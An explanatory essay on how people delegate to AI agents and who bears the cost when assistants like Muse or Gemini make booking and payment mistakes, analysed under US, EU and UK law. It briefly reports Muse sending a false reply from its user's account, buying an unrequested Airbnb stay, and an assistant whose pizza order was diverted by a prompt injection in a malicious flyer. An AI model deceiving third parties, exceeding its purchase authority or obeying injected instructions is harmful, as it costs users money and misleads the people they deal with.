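People can give an agent more permission when it interrupts them, as most of the users in *Options, Not Clicks* did when they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of a request. These were different people, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is plausible because people setting rules in advance think about what could go wrong, while people interrupted during another task want the question to go away. A permission granted that way is poor evidence of what someone would delegate after thinking about it.

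People's refusals only partly match the five tests. The least popular action in Yan's study was a public post that would have revealed that the user was away from home. But participants who were asked about every action let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet as often as they let it buy insurance. They may have thought the timesheet was worthless or overlooked the word "permanently".

Some people limit what an assistant can do even after using it. The four researchers who wore VisionClaw every day still wouldn't let it buy things unchecked. Robb largely disconnected Muse from his apps after the sale, though he told the Associated Press he would consider reconnecting it.

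It is harder to establish whether delegating weakens people's own judgement. *Defining AI Agents* warns of over-reliance even on agents at the first level of autonomy. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but that result concerns attention, which may recover after a rest. Someone whose assistant has answered their employer's messages for a year might get worse at deciding what to write, but a study of a single session can't show that.

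There is even less evidence about responsibility, but Robb's exchange with Muse suggests how a user's sense of it could weaken. Muse wrote that the false reply was "on me", although the apology went out from Robb's account and the negative rating stayed on it. A user who reads such a message may feel less responsible for what happened, but the buyer had no reason to hold Robb less responsible. SMARTmania reports that the buyer couldn't reliably tell from the chat which messages came from a person. Robb has proposed labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse", which would have given the buyer some reason to doubt that anyone was coming down.

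## Who pays when the assistant makes a mistake

Suppose the traveller in New York asks for a ride to JFK, but the assistant books one to LaGuardia and the traveller notices only on arrival. The ride costs $60 and the missed flight another $400. The traveller, the assistant's maker, the ride company and the card issuer could each bear some of that $460.

The ride company has the easiest defence because it received an order for LaGuardia and drove there. It would owe a refund if its driver had gone to a different airport, but not for a mistake in the order. The card issuer paid a genuine bill for a ride that took place. The cost therefore falls to the traveller or the maker, and makers have written their terms with this dispute in mind.

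### What the companies' terms promise

Google tells users of screen automation, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task," and says this includes mistakes and unexpected purchases. Under that statement, the traveller pays the whole $460. A court might not enforce it as written, because it appears on a help page and Google promises on its shop page that Gemini never finalises a booking before the user taps. A traveller whose phone booked the car without a tap could cite that promise, but one who approved the booking would have a weaker argument.

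Meta's British terms are somewhat better for the user. Muse launched in the UK on 24 November 2026, after several weeks of talks between Meta and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. The CMA (2026) announced that Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer, but did not specify which clauses. Media Drum World, citing WIRED, reports that Meta must now use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. In the same terms, Meta acknowledges that Muse's output can be inaccurate and that Muse may not complete actions as intended.

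Meta's promise of reasonable care doesn't guarantee that Muse will get the airport right. To win, the traveller would have to show that Meta had fallen below the standard of a competent provider, and even a competent provider's assistant makes mistakes. Evidence that Muse often confused airports and that Meta had known for months would help, but Meta publishes no error rates. British law already puts a duty of reasonable care into contracts for consumer services and stops companies from excluding it. The written promise may matter most to people who use Muse for free, since without it they could face a dispute over whether they had a contract.

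Some Muse purchases also come with protection from Stripe's Link, which Meta says covers damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. That would help someone whose new headphones arrived broken, but none of these protections fits a ride like the trip to LaGuardia.

A buyer may not know whether Link's protection applies. An independent inspection of Muse's software found three checkout paths, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. If Muse pays with a card the buyer has saved at a shop, the buyer probably has only that card's protection.

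### American law on a mistaken order

The main American statute on contracts made by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has enacted. Under Section 14, software can form a binding contract even if no person knew what it was doing or reviewed the terms. In those states, therefore, a traveller can't escape a booking just because software made it.

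It is less clear whose program the assistant was. The official comments treat an "electronic agent" as a tool and hold the person who uses a tool responsible for the results. The traveller uses the assistant to book a car, but Google or Meta runs it, chooses the model and can change it overnight. The drafters foresaw some of this difficulty, writing that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if it did.

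Section 10 of the Act lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's software cancel the result if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, return anything they received, and not have benefited from it. Companies can't remove this right by contract.

The right suits a traveller who types the wrong airport into a ride app that has no review screen, but it is a poor fit when the assistant makes the mistake. In that case the traveller correctly said "JFK", and the software that made the error was arguably the traveller's own. A lawyer could answer that the assistant belongs to its maker and that a misheard request is an error in dealing with it, but the contract the traveller wants to cancel is with the ride company. No court seems to have decided this question.

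A traveller who notices the mistake while the car is still on its way might be able to cancel under Section 10, because they haven't received anything yet. By the time they reach LaGuardia, they have used the ride. Where Section 10 doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. It rarely releases someone from a contract when the other side had no reason to suspect a mistake, and a ride company has no reason to suspect one in an order for LaGuardia.

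The New York traveller can't rely on Section 10. Federal law applies there too, and it upholds contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". But it doesn't specify when an AI assistant's mistake is attributable to its user, which is what the dispute is about.

### Whether the payment was unauthorised

The traveller might ask the bank to cover the loss instead. Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and bank transfers, limits what a consumer can lose to an unauthorised payment. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

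The ride to LaGuardia fits every part of this definition poorly. The traveller received a ride, though a useless one, and had asked the assistant to book and pay for a car. It also isn't clear that "someone" initiated the payment, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. The traveller would have to argue that the maker initiated it through its software.

A consumer has a better case when the assistant buys something nobody requested, as Muse reportedly did with an Airbnb stay, but a rule in the official commentary complicates it. If a consumer gives someone a card and permission to use it, and that person exceeds the permission, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting the person's payments. The commentary gives a relative and a co-worker as examples, and a bank would compare the assistant to a relative who borrowed the card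 for groceries and bought a television.

The consumer could reply that nobody gave Muse a card, because Muse never sees the card number. But the regulation defines an access device to include any means of reaching the account, so a wallet set up for an agent may well count as one. The question will remain open until a court or the regulator decides it.

A different federal rule covers credit cards and caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The cap may not protect a wearer whose assistant buys something by mistake, because the rule doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A shop that receives an order from a customer's logged-in assistant has some reason to think the customer sent it.

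Prompt injection is even harder to classify. Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised if a thief obtained the consumer's card or code through fraud. The attacker who diverted a pizza with a malicious flyer needed neither, because the assistant already had permission to pay. The customer is as much a victim as someone who lost a card to a scammer, but the regulation protects them less clearly.

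### European rules on payments and orders

A traveller in Paris whose assistant chose Orly instead of Charles de Gaulle would start with more legal protection. But Google offers screen automation only in the United States and South Korea, so the feature is not yet available where this law applies.

European payment law requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The payer must prove their identity with two of three things: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The European Banking Authority accepts voice recognition as the third kind of proof, so a spoken approval could supply one of the two required.

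For a remote payment, the bank must also link the authentication to one amount and one payee, and show the payer both. If the fare changes from €58 to €85, the approval no longer works. This protects the payer well against an altered price but not against a wrong destination, because a ride to either airport could appear as "€58 to the ride company".

Banks may skip the identity check for some payments, including many under €30 and payments to a company the customer has listed as trusted. If a bank skips the check and the payment was unauthorised, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. This rule protects someone whose assistant was hijacked more than someone whose assistant misheard a request for a ride, because the second customer did consent to pay for a ride.

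Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a company selling online must make sure the consumer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay. If the consumer orders with a button, its label must make the obligation unmistakable, for example "order with obligation to pay". Otherwise the consumer isn't bound by the order. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute over a hotel booking that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the page makes it obvious that the booking costs money.

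The directive excludes passenger transport from most of its rules, so the traveller can't use the 14-day right to change their mind. But companies that sell rides online still have to follow the rule on acknowledging payment, which the directive expressly keeps.

How the rule applies to spoken orders is unsettled. The duty to obtain an explicit acknowledgement doesn't depend on a button, so it should cover speech too. Answering "yes" to "Shall I book it?" may not be enough, because the question doesn't mention payment. Asking "Book it and pay €58?" would be much safer for the ride company.

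The problem is different when an agent presses a correctly labelled button. The ride company can argue that it complied with the directive. The traveller can reply that the *consumer* has to acknowledge the payment, and the consumer never saw the button. If the traveller won, the ride company would lose the fare because of an assistant it neither built nor chose. Companies would then have good reason to require customers to tap the button themselves, or to block agents, as Amazon has done for its own reasons. The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled on either kind of order.

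The EU's new rules on defective products will cover only some of the harm that an assistant's mistakes cause. They apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product, so a software maker can be liable for a defect without being at fault. But they cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial loss. A traveller injured on a staircase because of faulty navigation could have a claim, but one who only missed a flight would not.

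### British card protection and the launch of Muse

British shoppers often rely on Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, which makes a credit card issuer liable alongside the seller if the seller breaches the contract or makes a false statement. It covers items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, so most rides are too cheap to qualify. Flights often cost enough, and easyJet is among Muse's British partners, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*.

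Suppose Muse books a £140 flight for Saturday when the user asked for Friday. Media Drum World reports advice from the consumer organisation Which? that it isn't yet known whether Section 75 credit card protection applies to purchases through an AI platform. Which? told the FCA that AI intermediaries could disrupt the chain between borrower, lender and supplier that this protection depends on. For instance, if Muse's payment service stood between the card and the airline, the card issuer might argue that it hadn't financed a purchase from the airline.

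Even if the chain linking the customer, card issuer and airline is unbroken, the airline has not breached its contract, because it sold a Saturday ticket and will fly on Saturday. Section 75 lets the customer bring against the card issuer the claims they have against the seller, and here they have none. The protection would therefore often not cover an assistant's own mistakes, even if it still applies when an AI intermediary makes the purchase, which is the question much of the public discussion concerns.

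Chargeback has no £100 threshold, but it has a similar weakness. Under the card networks' rules, a bank can reclaim a payment from the seller, usually because the goods never came or weren't as described, or because the cardholder didn't authorise the payment. If an assistant misunderstands the wearer and orders the wrong ticket, and the seller supplies the ticket ordered, none of these grounds applies unless the bank accepts that the misunderstanding made the payment unauthorised.

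Discussing nine pizzas that an agent bought in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox, TrueLayer's Simoneschi said existing buyer protection would apply if an agent ordered the wrong product, Media Drum World reports. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's March guidance, a retailer is responsible for its own AI agent even if another company built it. But the guidance covers only agents that a business uses to deal with its customers, so it doesn't settle what happens when a customer's own assistant gets the order wrong.

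Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said at a panel discussion that Meta had declined a suggestion to test Muse jointly in the regulator's sandbox before the public used it. Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*, also relaying WIRED, reports that the FCA wanted to study how Muse dealt with ordinary consumers and was concerned about users who don't fully grasp the consequences of their instructions. Payne said such tests usually take weeks or months to prepare and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. A full test would therefore probably have delayed the launch. Meta responded that it had "engaged constructively" with regulators.

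Meta limited the British version of Muse, which can't read bank balances, investments or mortgage details, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). It can still make purchases with the user's approval. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*.

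In their statements that month, the regulators did not say who would refund a customer for a wrong booking. The CMA requires that terms contain no "surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies", a rule more about clarity and fairness than about who pays. The FCA advised people to check what protections they have, "if any". Its guidance for companies, *Our approach to Agentic AI*, asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent and what liabilities would follow, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A cautious bank could respond by declining all such payments.

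Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to develop a framework with industry that covers delegated authority and accountability. But the FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of AI's long-term effect on retail finance, cautions that the arrival of agents is not a reason to rush to write rules. Until more specific rules exist, British customers who lose money through an agent's mistake will have to base their claims on laws that assume a person placed the order.

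### What a recorded "yes" changes

A bus might go past while the assistant reads out the long confirmation quoted earlier, in which LaGuardia is easy to miss between a street address and a fare. If the traveller says "yes", the log might contain only a destination, a price, a time and the word "approved".

That entry weakens nearly every claim the traveller has. The ride company can use it to show that the traveller accepted the order, and the bank can use it to show that the traveller authorised the payment. If Section 10 applies, the question arguably gave the traveller the required chance to correct the error. The maker can also cite the question as evidence that it took reasonable care. Media Drum World similarly says of Muse's approval button that someone who taps yes on a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't theirs.

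Yet the approval is poor evidence that the traveller noticed the airport. When Anthropic showed paid testers a dangerous command it had planted, more than 86% approved it, even though they could read it. A company can therefore shift a loss to its users by asking for their approval, even if asking stops few mistakes. A vague question shifts the loss about as well as a clear one.

Customers have some legal protection. Under European payment rules, which Britain has kept in similar form, a record that a card or app was used isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The CMA also expects users to get "the right information at the right time", so a British customer could argue that a summary that left out the airport fell short. No court seems to have applied either rule to a spoken confirmation.

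A better log would make these disputes easier to resolve. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) advises companies that integrate an agent to agree in their contracts which records each side can see, so they can later reconstruct the user's request, the agent's actions and the safeguards that applied. A wearer needs the same records, plus the exact words of the spoken summary. If the log shows "JFK" in the request and "LaGuardia" in the order, the wearer's "yes" is much weaker evidence that they chose LaGuardia.

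### Whether the maker should pay

Economists often favour placing a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose an assistant sends ten of every 1,000 airport rides to the wrong airport, and each mistake costs $460. The average loss is $4.60 per ride. If the maker had to pay for these mistakes and could halve them by spending $1 per ride, it would avoid $2.30 in losses per ride. If wearers pay instead, the maker gains nothing from spending that dollar except any benefit to its reputation.

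The maker can also spread the loss among its customers. Adding $4.60 to each airport ride would annoy them, but few would find it as hard to pay as an unexpected bill for $460. If customers wouldn't pay the extra $4.60, that would suggest the assistant wasn't yet good enough to book airport rides.

If the maker pays for mistakes, wearers have less reason to check what the assistant does. If they caught 80% of wrong bookings when they had to pay and 40% when the maker did, three times as many would get through (60% instead of 20%). Some wearers would also change their minds about a booking and falsely claim that they had asked for a different day. Such claims would be hard to disprove because only the wearer knows what they meant.

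If makers had to pay for their assistants' mistakes, they might require so many confirmations that wearers stopped listening, or not let the assistants book flights at all. Meta could afford the refunds, but the volunteers behind an open-source agent such as OpenClaw could not. Some mistakes are also the wearer's fault, as when the assistant relies on an old calendar entry that the wearer never deleted.

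These objections count against making the maker pay for every mistake, but they don't justify Google's opposite rule, which makes the user pay even for unauthorised purchases. Dividing the loss according to what the log records would leave both the maker and the user with some incentive to prevent mistakes.

| What the log shows | A reasonable division |
|---|---|
| The traveller said "LaGuardia" by mistake | Traveller pays |
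| The traveller said "JFK", and the assistant booked LaGuardia without asking | Maker pays the fare and the flight |
| The traveller said "JFK" and approved a summary that left out the airport | Maker pays the fare and the flight |
| The traveller said "JFK" and approved a short question that began with "LaGuardia" | Maker refunds the fare, traveller bears the flight |
| The order said JFK, and the driver went to LaGuardia | Ride company pays |

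Under this division, a maker would gain from asking a clear question but not a vague one. It would still have to produce a log that could cost it money. A regulator could address this by presuming that the wearer's account is correct when the maker can't show what its assistant heard and said.
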